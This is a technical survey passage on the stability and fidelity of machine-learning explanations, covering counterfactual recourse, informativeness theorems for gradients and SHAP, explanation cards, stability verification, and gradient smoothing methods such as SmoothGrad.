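Few models in practical use have convex target sets, so Fokkema and colleagues give a more general result, which also covers goals that depend on where a person starts. If the target set is closed and changes continuously with the input, the nearest counterfactual is continuous on the set of inputs where it is unique. In one of their examples, the model is e^(‖x‖) and people want to double their output, which takes a move of about 0.69 directly away from the origin. They exclude the origin from the input space because every direction is equally good there. The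 explanation is then continuous on all remaining inputs, but it can still be too unstable to be useful. The inputs (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) get opposite advice, and the distance between their explanations is about 69 times the distance between the inputs.

For models with one feature, Fokkema and colleagues characterise exactly when both requirements can hold. It must be possible to assign everyone who has recourse to a group that should move left or a group that should move right, and everyone who is already satisfied to one of these or to a group that should stay put, so that:

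- the advice works for everyone in each group, and
- no two groups touch, in the sense that no member of one group is a limit of members of another.

The second condition is slightly weaker for people who stay put. Those who move can be arbitrarily close to them, as long as no limit point of the staying group needs to move. For the parabola with a curvature of 2, the sets L and R together cover the whole line, and a line can't be divided into two parts that don't touch. Below the critical curvature, there is a gap between the groups. An overlap does no harm when one set contains the other, because everyone can get the same advice.

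The result extends to models with several features if people can change only one at a time. Each feature and direction then has its own group. Suppose that a bank approves anyone whose income or balance reaches 1, and that applicants can raise either by at most 0.1. An applicant with an income of 0.95 and a balance of 0.5 has to raise the income, while one with the two figures reversed has to raise the balance. Applicants who could raise either, such as those with 0.95 for both, connect the two groups, so a method that always names one useful factor has to switch abruptly from one factor to the other somewhere among them. In this case, the bank's two conflicting letters could both be good advice, and no method that names a single factor could have prevented the conflict.

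### Whether rare jumps matter

For a classifier like the one with the circle, the inputs with more than one nearest counterfactual have measure zero, which means that an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one of them. Fokkema and colleagues argue that these inputs still matter, because everyone in the neighbourhood of such an input could find a similar person with a very different explanation.

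The size of that group depends on the shape of the rejected region. In the circle, 0.25% of the area lies within 0.05 of the centre. In a long strip 2 units wide, the jumps lie all along the midline, and 5% of the area is within 0.05 of them. Adding features that do not affect the decision does not change that share.

If a model oscillates rapidly, every rejected input can be close to a point where the counterfactual explanation jumps. For example, if a model accepts inputs where sin(100x) is at least zero, its rejected bands are 0.031 wide, so every rejected input is within 0.016 of the middle of a band, where the nearest counterfactual switches from one edge to the other. But the edges are only 0.031 apart, so each jump is small. A bank using such a model would give similar applicants contradictory advice, but the recommended changes would be so small that the contradiction would do little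 harm.

Fokkema and colleagues expect problem cases in most non-trivial models, including neural networks, decision trees and linear models with an added quadratic term. They did not measure how many real people are near a jump, and the geometry allows the number to be negligible or large. Where the two requirements conflict, they would put recourse first, because helping people change a decision is the purpose of such explanations. That seems right for a single applicant, but instability also has drawbacks. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that people may take it as evidence that the model is unfair, and reject the explanation or the whole system.

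### Giving several explanations at once

Another way to avoid the conflict is to report every direction that works instead of choosing one. For x², people between −0.75 and 0.75 would learn that they can move in either direction, so neighbours near zero would not get opposite advice.

This does not remove every jump, because the option of going left disappears from the list just beyond 0.75. The change is milder than before, since neighbours on either side of 0.75 still share the option of going right, but the list is not continuous in the strictest sense. Fokkema and colleagues suggest using one of the mathematical definitions of continuity for sets, some of which allow changes of this kind.

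In *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, Leofante and Potyka (2023) propose a method that lists every counterfactual whose distance from the input is at most ε more than that of the nearest one. They prove that if two inputs of the same class are less than ε/2 apart, each input's nearest counterfactual also appears in the other's list. Moving the input by a distance s puts the old nearest counterfactual at most s farther away and brings any other at most s closer, so the old one is farther than the new nearest by at most 2s, which is less than ε. Counterfactuals near the cutoff lack this guarantee, and a tiny change to the input can remove them from the list.

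For the circle, with ε at 0.05 and the input at (0.01, 0), the list includes every point on the circle. The list is stable, but it gives the person no particular direction to move in. Such lists are usually infinite when features are continuous, so Leofante and Potyka also developed a practical version that returns at most five counterfactuals. It starts from nearby training examples of the other class, keeps those that lie in sufficiently different directions, and moves each one towards the input until it is close to the decision boundary.

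They tested it on small neural networks for five tabular datasets and compared it with DiCE, a standard method that also returns several counterfactuals. After adding noise to an input, they matched each counterfactual in the old list with the closest one in the new list, and vice versa. The table shows the average distance and, in brackets, the distance for the worst matches.

| Dataset | Leofante and Potyka's method | DiCE |
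|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.09 (0.24) | 0.18 (0.38) |
| Air pollution | 0.07 (0.16) | 0.16 (0.26) |
| Online news | 0.21 (0.52) | 0.61 (0.94) |

The new method is clearly more stable than DiCE, but its worst matches are still far apart. On the diabetes data, its counterfactuals were on average 0.52 from the input, so a worst-match distance of 0.24 is nearly half the average change a patient would have to make. The guarantee holds for the full list but not for a list of five. The comparison also does not show how much of the stability comes from giving several counterfactuals, because both methods do so.

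Fokkema and colleagues propose another way to avoid the conflict, which is to describe the advice with different features. For the profile pictures, the same advice, "increase the contrast between yourself and the background", is correct for every rejected picture. This works for the same reason that a single quadratic formula can explain a parabola at every point. The method requires a feature that people understand and in which the model is simple, and there may not be one.

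### Models whose output jumps

A model's output can itself jump, as a decision tree's does at each split. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* contains a proof that no "locally faithful" explanation is stable at such a point. By its definition, an explanation E is locally faithful at x if there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every x′ in some neighbourhood of x,

the distance between E(x) and E(x′) ≥ c ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

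The proof is that if inputs arbitrarily close to x have outputs that differ from f(x) by at least η, their explanations differ from E(x) by at least cη. The change in the explanation therefore does not shrink to zero as the inputs approach x.

The conclusion follows almost entirely from the definition, which requires the explanation to change whenever the output does. A correct explanation can stay the same when the output changes. For example, the gradient of 100x is constant and describes the model perfectly, but it counts as locally unfaithful. Similarly, suppose a model returns 0 for incomes below $50,000 and 1 for incomes of $50,000 or more. That rule is a complete explanation on both sides of the threshold, but it also fails the definition.

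The definition also admits bad explanations. An attribution that assigned the whole output to a feature the model ignores would satisfy it with c = 1. The definition excludes constant explanations, as intended, but satisfying it is neither necessary nor sufficient for fidelity.

SHAP values do satisfy the definition, with c = 1/√d for d features, but the bound by Günther and colleagues already implies that they jump wherever the model does. The theorem does not cover curvature, since a continuous model can be arbitrarily sharply curved without its output jumping. The parabola has equal outputs at −0.01 and 0.01, so the definition does not require the explanations for those inputs to differ.

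The remarks that accompany the theorem state that it does not make reliable explanations impossible in general, and suggest either smoothing the model or measuring stability away from its jumps. Potyka and colleagues had already gone further in 2022, arguing that an explanation should reflect a model's abrupt changes and that we should demand robust scores only when the model is robust. That rule is reasonable for explanations of what a model does, but it doesn't settle the conflict over recourse, because recourse advice has to change abruptly even for a model as smooth as x².

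### Correlated features and retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a similar-sounding theorem about a different kind of stability. It considers rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. The paper calls a ranking stable if retraining the model doesn't change it, faithful if it agrees with each model's importance scores, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order.

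Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated. Two training runs can then produce equally good models, one of which relies more on income and the other on the ratio. A complete and stable ranking has to put the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. This proof doesn't involve nearby inputs or curvature, and it applies even to Lasso, which produces linear models. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer, and they found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

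Their remedy, like the set-valued one, does not always give a single answer. They average the importance scores over many retrained models and report a tie when two features' averages are too close to rank reliably. With at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of comparisons change order. But the averaged ranking describes what models trained on these data tend to rely on. An applicant rejected by one particular model may need to know what that model relied on, even if another training run would have given a different answer.

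## What can be concluded from an explanation of a highly curved model

A gradient correctly describes the model at the input where it is computed, however curved the model is. But an applicant who reads it wants to know about other inputs, such as what her own would be after a year of saving. Günther and colleagues ask when an explanation supports any conclusion about other inputs, and the answer depends on what the reader already knows about the model.

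### What a reader can rule out

Let F be the set of functions that the reader thinks the model could be, such as all linear functions or all decision trees. The reader then learns two things about the input x₀:

- The prediction narrows F to **F_predict**, the functions with the same output at x₀ as the model.
- The explanation narrows F_predict to **F_explain**, the functions that would also get the same explanation at x₀.

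An explanation that only repeats the score is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't narrow the set at all. Günther and colleagues call such an explanation trivial.

An explanation that rules out only a few functions may not help the reader. A decision tree's output is flat between its splits, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. A reader who learns that the gradient is zero at an input x₀ can rule out trees with a split exactly at x₀. But for each of those trees, there is a nearly identical tree with the split slightly to one side, and the two give the same outputs on almost any data.

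Günther and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, which compares the combinations of outputs that the functions in each set could produce on randomly drawn inputs. The explanation is informative if there is a nonzero chance that F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict. If it is uninformative, every combination that was possible on those inputs before the reader saw the explanation is still possible afterwards. The 2025 version of the paper based its test on how well each set of functions can fit random labels. The November 2026 revision adopted the present test, which is easier to pass, so failing it is a stronger negative result.

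### Straight lines and nearly straight lines

For a reader who knows that the model is linear, the output and gradient at one input determine the model everywhere. This changes if the model may also have tiny wiggles. Take

f(x) = x − 0.001 sin(2000x)

which never differs from x by more than 0.001. Raising x from 0 to 0.1 raises the output by about 0.1, yet the slope at 0 is −1. The curvature reaches 4,000.

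Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for functions that stay within a fixed distance of some linear function, however small that distance is. Someone who knows that a model is almost linear still can't use its gradient to find out which linear function it is close to.

### Why a limit on the slope is not enough

Their Theorem 5.2 covers more realistic models, on a bounded input space:

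| What the reader knows about the model | Is the gradient informative? |
|---|---|
| It is differentiable | No |
| Its gradient is continuous and its slope stays below a known limit | No |
| It is a polynomial | No |
| Its slope and its curvature both have known limits | Yes |
| It is a polynomial with known limits on its degree and coefficients | Yes |

Every polynomial has some largest curvature on a bounded space, but the reader doesn't know what it is, so gradients are uninformative for polynomials in general.

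To see why the negative results hold, suppose that the reported gradient is 1 and the reader wants to know the model's outputs at some other inputs. Take any function g with the right output at x₀ but the wrong gradient, say −1. We can change g only at points closer to x₀ than any of the other inputs, so that its gradient at x₀ becomes 1 while its output there stays the same. The new function matches the prediction and the explanation, and it still has g's outputs at all the other inputs. The reader therefore cannot rule out any of those outputs.

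A limit on the slope does not prevent this. Günther and colleagues bend g by adding a small wave,

(1/k) sin(k D·(x − x₀)) φ(x)

where D is the required change in the gradient, and φ equals 1 at x₀ and fades to 0 by distance r. The wave changes the gradient at x₀ by exactly D. With a suitable φ and a large enough k, the slope stays under its limit. But the curvature near x₀ reaches about k‖D‖², which grows without limit as k does.

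A cap on curvature rules out such waves. If the curvature is at most β, a function with slope 1 at x₀ in the direction of the gradient rises by at least t − βt²/2 over a distance t in that direction. A function with slope −1 falls by at least as much. The two can have the same output only if t is at least 2/β, so the output at a closer point in that direction is enough to distinguish them.

### How far a reader can trust the gradient

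Write s for the length of the gradient at x₀. Following the gradient for a distance t raises the output by at least

st − βt²/2

which is positive as long as t is less than 2s/β. With a gradient of length 1 and a curvature of at most 10, this distance is 2 × 1/10 = 0.2. The function x − 5x² shows that no better guarantee is possible, since its slope at 0 is 1 but its output is back to 0 at x = 0.2 and negative beyond.

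The guaranteed rise is largest halfway, at a distance of 0.1, where it is s²/(2β) = 0.05. Suppose these numbers describe the bank's model around the applicant who scored 0.46 and needs 0.50, with the features on a common scale. She is certain to get the loan if she moves between 0.055 and 0.145 in the direction of the gradient. A shorter move may not raise her score enough, and a longer one may take her past a peak, so that her score falls again. If the curvature could exceed 12.5, no move along the gradient would be guaranteed to get her the loan.

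The guarantee holds over a shorter distance in other directions. At 60 degrees to the gradient, the distance halves to 0.1. The inputs where the output is certain to be higher than at x₀ fill a ball of radius s/β whose surface passes through x₀.

Srinivas and colleagues measured an average normalised curvature of 271 for a standard image network. Even if the limit on normalised curvature, β/s, were no higher than this average, a reader could trust the gradient only over a distance of 0.0074.

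### Stating the stability of the explanation

Few model owners can give a useful curvature limit for all inputs. Günther and colleagues show that a local one is enough. In their Definition D.3, the provider reports a radius r and a number δ along with the explanation, such that

‖E(x) − E(y)‖ ≤ δ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y within r of x₀.

According to Proposition D.4, a gradient reported in this way is informative even if the reader knows only a limit on the model's slope. The model can still be arbitrarily curved elsewhere, but a sharp wave close to x₀ would exceed that limit.

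For a gradient, δ bounds the curvature inside the ball, so the earlier calculation applies only up to the distance r. With s = 1, δ = 10 and r = 0.05, the reader can rely on the gradient up to a distance of 0.05 rather than 0.2.

The proposition requires the explanation to be the exact gradient. Without that requirement, a bank that gives income as the reason in every letter could truthfully report δ = 0 and an unlimited radius, because its explanation never changes.

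### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The other common methods have similar limits. An anchor is a rule such as "income below $55,000 and balance below $5,000". It is reported with its precision, which is the share of matching inputs that the model assigns to the same class as x₀.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is | Extra knowledge that makes it informative |
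|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | a decision tree | the tree's maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree | the tree's maximum depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | (always informative for trees) | none needed |
| Some counterfactual | a decision tree, or a continuous or differentiable function | the tree's maximum depth, or a slope limit and the score at the counterfactual |
| The closest counterfactual | (informative for all of these) | none needed |

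Depth matters for trees much as curvature does for smooth models, because a deep tree can change its output over arbitrarily short distances. SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous, randomly drawn inputs almost never share a value with x₀. A deep enough tree can therefore give each drawn input its own tiny region with any output, and adjust its output elsewhere to keep the average the same, without changing the SHAP values. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K regions, so it cannot do this for a large enough sample.

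The closest counterfactual is informative because every input nearer to x₀ has the original class. But most software searches for counterfactuals by trial and error and cannot guarantee finding the closest one. Any other counterfactual shows the class of only one input, unless the reader knows a limit on the model's slope. For example, suppose the class changes where the score crosses zero and the slope never exceeds 2. If a counterfactual scores 0.1, every input within 0.05 of it has the same class.

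Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, except that overlapping anchors can sometimes combine into a rule that always holds. Borrowers who pooled their letters would still need to know something about how complicated the bank's model is.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, in which providers report where an explanation holds and which conclusions it supports. One of their cards is for an applicant in a German credit dataset who has to save 100 Deutschmarks to get a loan. According to the card, this advice remains valid with higher savings, housing makes no difference, and opening a checking account could invalidate the advice. The model is a single decision tree, so the provider can read the exact limits from its splits.

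The card shows SHAP values for the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. In one heart-disease example, these neighbours are between 29 and 62 years old. The card gives a doctor a much better idea of the variation than a single number would, but 50 examples cannot prove that the values are stable throughout the region.

Stable SHAP values can also mislead. In another example, the SHAP value for age rose with age among a patient's neighbours, but raising that patient's age in the model lowered the predicted risk, because the SHAP values of other features changed too. The card therefore also shows how much each neighbour's prediction changes when only age changes.

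Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values with guaranteed tolerances are informative if the tolerances are small enough. For scores between 0 and 1, the tolerances must add up to less than f(x₀) or less than 1 − f(x₀). An explanation can meet this condition and still be of little use. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.05 each, the applicant who scored 0.46 could conclude only that similar applicants score no more than 0.96. To be sure that similar applicants would also be refused, she would need tolerances that add up to less than 0.04.

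The proof uses the tolerances only to limit how far the model's output can vary, since stable SHAP values require a stable model. A bank could give the same guarantee without SHAP values by telling an applicant that similar applicants score within 0.04 of her. The theorem is a better argument for reporting the model's stability than for reporting SHAP values.

Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help providers meet the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act, which apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027. They have not yet tested whether cards reduce misinterpretation.

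### How strong the argument is

An informative explanation can still be nearly useless. In the example with a gradient of 1 and a curvature limit of 10, the inputs guaranteed to have a higher output fill a ball of radius 0.1. If features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that ball contains about 3% of all inputs when there are two features, and about one in four billion when there are ten. Günther and colleagues call informativeness "necessary, but by no means sufficient", and leave the question of how much information an explanation carries to future work.

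Another objection to the negative results is that they require certainty. An anchor with a precision of 99% counts as uninformative for deep trees because its exceptions might include every input in the sample. Yet if ten random people match the rule, there is a 90% chance that all ten get the same class, which is useful to know. SHAP values also give the model's average output, since they add up to the difference between the prediction and that average. Günther and colleagues suggest extending the framework to conclusions that are only highly probable.

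This objection is weaker for gradients, because a gradient contains no information about how often the model behaves in a certain way. Sharp bends right next to an applicant may well be rare, but a reader who relies on this is making an assumption about curvature for which the explanation provides no evidence.

A trained model may also be much simpler than its type allows. A bank might set no limit on depth and still train a tree only four levels deep. SHAP values for this tree would be informative to anyone who knew its depth, so the theorems do not imply that the values are useless. But an applicant who has not been told the depth cannot distinguish this tree from one with thousands of tiny regions. The results are therefore a reason to disclose more about the model, rather than to stop explaining it. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still provide useful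 hints for debugging or exploring data, where a wrong guess does little harm. They prove their theorems for tabular data and leave text and language models to later research.

### Verifying a stability radius

A stated radius is useful only if it is correct, and checking it means ruling out a sharp bend in the model anywhere within that radius. How hard this is depends on the checker's access to the model.

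Someone with the model's weights can calculate an upper limit on its curvature. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a formula that takes little compute for deep networks whose activation functions have bounded first and second derivatives, which includes softplus but not ReLU. This limit covers every input, so it must be at least as high as the curvature at the most curved point in the input space. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) limits the curvature within a chosen region instead.

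*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives a bound on how fast the gradient can move away from its value at one particular input. The bound is enough to calculate how far from that input a reader can trust the gradient, but Definition D.3 also requires comparing every other pair of inputs in the ball.

*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds a limit on how fast the Hessian changes. If the curvature is 2 at the input and changes by at most 40 per unit of distance, it is at most 6 within a radius of 0.1. The true curvature never exceeds any of these limits, but it can be well below them. A limit that is ten times too high makes the trusted distance ten times too short.

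A checker without the model's weights can only query the model. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, search for the largest box around an input in which that input's explanation stays accurate enough. They test points inside a box, shrink it if the explanation fails at any of them, and enlarge it if it fails at none. No finite number of queries can make the result certain. For example, 10,000 random queries will almost certainly find a failure if the explanation fails at one point in 1,000, but will miss every failure 99% of the time if it fails at one in a million. In a sharply curved model, failures can be confined to regions that small, like the waves in Günther and colleagues' proof.

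On an artificial function with 1,000 features, random search found the correct box in 0.6 seconds, using up to 10,000 queries for each of ten boxes, while a general-purpose optimiser took 289 seconds. Too few queries can produce a box that is too large. With ten features and ten queries per box, one version of the method produced boxes with an average half-width of 0.142, when the correct value was 0.1.

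These tests measured fidelity. Testing stability takes more computation because every point needs its own explanation. If each explanation takes 1,000 model queries, testing 100,000 points takes 100 million. Reusing a box's explanation for other inputs inside it can offset some of the queries spent finding the box. On a credit dataset, Dhurandhar and colleagues covered the data this way with less than 20% of the queries that LIME needed to explain every case separately.

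If a limit on the model's slope is known, a small box where the explanation is accurate enough can be found without querying the model. Suppose the explanation may be wrong by at most 0.03, the gradient has length 1 and the slope limit is 2. The paper's formula then gives a radius of 0.01. A curvature limit of 10 would give a radius of 0.077, because the gradient's error is at most 5 times the square of the distance from the input.

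Applicants and campaign groups usually cannot choose which inputs to query, and see only the decisions and explanations that people receive. The method that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg propose for them needs a lot of data, even when the regions are fairly large. Suppose the smallest region contains 1% of the population, and the auditor wants to find explanations that are wrong for more than 10% of the people in their region, give or take one percentage point. The method then needs about a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs access to the model.

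## Smoothing the explanation

A bank that wants more stable explanations but cannot change its model can average each explanation over nearby inputs. This smoothing does not change the bank's decisions. Researchers disagree about whether it makes the explanations less faithful, largely because they measure fidelity at different distances from the input.

### Two ways to smooth a gradient

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at n noisy copies of the input, where the noise usually comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It takes n gradient calculations instead of one, and n is typically between 10 and 50.

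β-smoothing, which Dombrowski and colleagues proposed, takes only one. It replaces every ReLU in the network with a softplus unit and calculates the gradient of the altered network, while the original network goes on making the predictions. Their limit on how far an explanation can turn is proportional to β, so a smaller β gives more stability. They found that a β of about 1 works well.

Suppose the earlier two-feature example uses ReLUs instead of softplus. At the input (0.05, −0.05), β-smoothing with β = 1 changes the explanation from (1, 0) to (0.512, 0.488), and SmoothGrad with σ = 1.74 gives (0.511, 0.489).

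Dombrowski and colleagues' Theorem 2 explains the match. For a network with a single unit, ReLU(w·x), it states that

the average of the gradient over noisy inputs = the gradient of softplus(w·x) with sharpness β/‖w‖

if the noise ε has the density

p(ε) = β / (e^(βε/2) + e^(−βε/2))²

The slope of a ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its average over noisy inputs is the probability that a noisy input is positive. For noise with this density, that probability is 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), which is also the slope of softplus. Dividing β by ‖w‖ accounts for the weights, which magnify the noise before it reaches the unit. The density is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.74/β, so for one unit, β-smoothing gives almost the same result as SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples.

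Nobody has extended the theorem to deeper networks, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods produce similar-looking maps in those networks. They also tried to manipulate the smoothed explanations directly, on 100 images, and found both methods much more robust than the plain gradient. However, the altered network can be a poor substitute for the original. For DenseNet-121, the softplus maps did not resemble the ReLU maps when β was below about 30, which is far above the value they recommend for smoothing.

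### Why averaging limits instability

Averaging the gradients over the noise gives the same result as averaging the model's outputs over the noise and then taking the gradient. SmoothGrad is therefore the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose curvature is limited even if the original model has kinks.

The limit exists because two nearby inputs have noisy copies in almost the same places. Most of what goes into the two averages is the same, so only the parts of the two clouds that don't overlap can make the averages differ. If the model's slope never exceeds G, then

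‖SmoothGrad(x′) − SmoothGrad(x)‖ ≤ 0.80 (G/σ) ‖x′ − x‖

If G = 1 and σ = 0.1, the local Lipschitz ratio is at most 8. Doubling σ halves this bound, and the number of features does not affect it.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, gave a limit of this form with 0.5 in place of 0.80. That constant is too small for |x|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, where SmoothGrad's ratio is 0.80/σ. The proof omits a factor of two when it converts the overlap of the clouds into a difference between averages, but the conclusion holds with 0.80.

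They also proved that the limit applies to a continuous form of LIME, which they call C-LIME. It draws normally distributed samples around x and fits a straight line to the model's outputs, without sorting the features into bins or weighting the samples by distance. With infinitely many samples, SmoothGrad and C-LIME give feature j the same attribution:

cov(aⱼ, f(a)) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of x. SmoothGrad is therefore the slope of the best straight-line fit to the model over the noisy neighbourhood, although it never fits a line.

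Smoothing does not make the explanation more stable for the parabola (h/2)x². SmoothGrad averages h(x + noise), which gives hx, the ordinary gradient. Averaging removes bends that cancel out within the neighbourhood, but the parabola bends in the same direction all the way across it.

The limit also applies only to an average over infinitely many samples. With n samples, the typical error in the average can be as large as G/√n, or 0.14G when n is 50. This sampling error differs from one input to the next unless the method reuses the same noise, so it can make explanations unstable even if the true averages are almost equal.

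This was not a serious problem when Agarwal and colleagues trained small networks on three datasets, including one with 15 features on bankruptcies among Polish companies. About 100 samples were enough for SmoothGrad and C-LIME to agree closely. SmoothGrad's explanations of neighbouring inputs became almost identical at about 200 samples, while C-LIME needed more. But the networks used a smooth activation function, and σ was 1 in the main tests. The real datasets' features also had a standard deviation of 1, so the noise was as large as the typical differences between companies, and explanations smoothed this much come close to describing the whole dataset.

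A steep drop in the model's output is much harder to sample. Suppose a bank's score is 0.6 for debts up to 1, falls to 0.4 by the time debt reaches 1.001, and stays there. For an applicant with a debt of 0.9 and a σ of 0.1, the true average slope is −0.48. With 50 samples, there is an 89% chance that none lands on the drop and SmoothGrad returns 0. If one sample does, it returns −4. C-LIME is more accurate here, with a standard error of about 0.1, because it compares outputs on either side of the drop and doesn't need a sample to land on it.

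### The case that smoothing improves fidelity

Yeh and colleagues argue that an explanation far more sensitive than the model must be unfaithful somewhere. Take two nearby inputs and use the explanation at each to predict how the output changes when the input moves by some displacement. Suppose that the two predictions differ by A, that the model's outputs at the two inputs differ by B, and that its outputs after the displacement differ by B′. The true effects of the displacement then differ by at most B + B′. If A is larger than that, the infidelity at one of the inputs must be at least

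((A − B − B′)/2)²

If A is 1 and the other two are 0.1, the infidelity at one of the inputs is at least 0.16. The argument counts against only some unstable explanations. For the parabola, the gradient's predictions change from one input to the next exactly as much as the true effects do, so the theorem gives no evidence against them, however large h is.

Yeh and colleagues describe a function whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Averaged over a very large region, the gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5) at every input. When the second feature goes from 11.9 to 15.9, the output rises by 2, which the smoothed gradient correctly predicts and the original gradient misses.

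Two theorems generalise this example. According to Theorem 4.1, the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation over the neighbourhood. An input that happens to lie next to a kink therefore benefits from calmer surroundings. Theorem 4.2 concerns fidelity:

infidelity of the smoothed explanation ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × the average infidelity of the original explanation over the neighbourhood

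Both constants depend on the errors that the neighbours' explanations make when applied to x.

- C₁ is small if the model responds to a displacement in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood, compared with the size of those errors.
- C₂ is small if the errors point in different directions and so cancel when averaged. It is never more than 1.

Smoothing is guaranteed to give lower infidelity than the neighbourhood's average if C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. This requires the model to change little across the neighbourhood while the explanations' errors point in conflicting directions. With C₁ at 0.01 and C₂ at 0.5, the smoothed explanation has at most 62.5% of the average infidelity. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, but it makes sense only for C₁ below 1/4, because the bound divides by 1 − 2√C₁, which is otherwise zero or negative.

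Their measurements from 2019 fit the theory. They averaged over 50 images per dataset and smoothed with 200 samples, changing each pixel by up to 0.2.

| Images and explanation | Max-sensitivity, before and after smoothing | Infidelity, before and after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), gradient | 0.86, 0.23 | 4.12, 1.84 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77, 0.22 | 2.75, 1.52 |
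| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |

Smoothing never worsened max-sensitivity or infidelity, but it improved both substantially only on MNIST. More smoothing was not always better. When Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

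The drop in infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 is also weak evidence about small changes to a digit, because the test used the whole difference between the digit and a noisy black image as the displacement. Such a large displacement favours explanations that describe the model over long distances. An explanation designed to minimise infidelity for this displacement had an infidelity of 0.51, far lower than the smoothed gradient's, but its max-sensitivity was higher, at 0.35.

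The smoothed explanations also didn't help people much. Yeh and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on the caption beside it, then asked 16 people to work out from explanations which one each classifier used. People were right 47% of the time with the gradient and 50% with SmoothGrad, a difference of one answer out of only 32 per method, and no better than guessing. With the explanation that had the least infidelity, they were right 88% of the time.

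### A smoothed explanation describes a smoothed model

The main objection to SmoothGrad is that it explains a smoothed version of the model, while the bank makes its decisions with the original. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) treats gradient smoothing as mollification, a standard way of replacing a rough function with a smooth one by averaging it against a kernel. Random sampling then estimates the gradient of the smooth function.

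Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a robust model has robust explanations without any smoothing. For other models, averaging explanations with a kernel makes them strictly more robust, but Tan and Tian argue that it can also make them less faithful, and prove that SmoothGrad involves this trade-off. Their experiments on six explanation methods and four types of network support the theory. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* likewise finds, using a quadratic approximation to the model, that more robust explanations are less accurate.

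In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues measured how far smoothing moves an explanation from the model. They defined the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the model and those of the smoother model that the explanation implies. This gap is hard to calculate because most explanation methods never construct the smoother model, so the paper uses a substitute based on how fine-grained the explanation looks.

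A heat map, like a sound, is a sum of waves. Speckled maps contain a lot of power at high spatial frequencies, and maps with broad patches contain little. The expected frequency is the average frequency of the map, weighted by power:

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

where S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that for images, fine detail in the gradient map reflects sharp changes in the network itself. Smoothing filters out this detail. For normally distributed noise, SmoothGrad multiplies a wave in the model by e^(−σ²ω²/2), where ω is now the wave's frequency as the input moves. It keeps 61% of a wave with σω = 1 but only 1% of one with σω = 3.

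As a substitute for the gap, the paper uses the absolute difference in expected frequency between the gradient and another explanation. The table shows averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. Grad-CAM builds a coarse heat map from one of the network's late layers.

| Network | Expected frequency of the gradient | Difference for SmoothGrad | Difference for Integrated Gradients | Difference for Grad-CAM |
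|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU | 0.390 | 0.104 | 0.007 | 0.097 |
| The same design trained with softplus | 0.202 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.130 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.041 |

SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by 27% on the plain ReLU network, about 6% on ResNet-50 and less than 1% on the transformer. The amount that smoothing removes from an explanation therefore depends heavily on the network, and it is small where the gradient is already smooth.

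Two explanations can be similarly fine-grained and still disagree, since their maps may highlight opposite corners of a picture. Integrated Gradients, for example, compares the image with a baseline instead of measuring slopes at the image itself, yet its maps are about as speckled as the gradient's. The figures are better evidence that SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM discard detail from some networks than that Integrated Gradients is faithful to any of the networks.

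### Fidelity at a point and over a neighbourhood

The two sides can both be right, because they test the explanation at different distances. The function from the previous section,

f(x) = x − 0.001 sin(2000x)

is a slow upward trend with a fine ripple. At x = 0 its slope is −1, and 0.0016 further on its slope is 3. SmoothGrad with σ at 0.01 averages over several ripples and returns 1 at every input. The table compares the changes in output that the two slopes predict when x rises from 0.

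| Rise in x | Actual change in output | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
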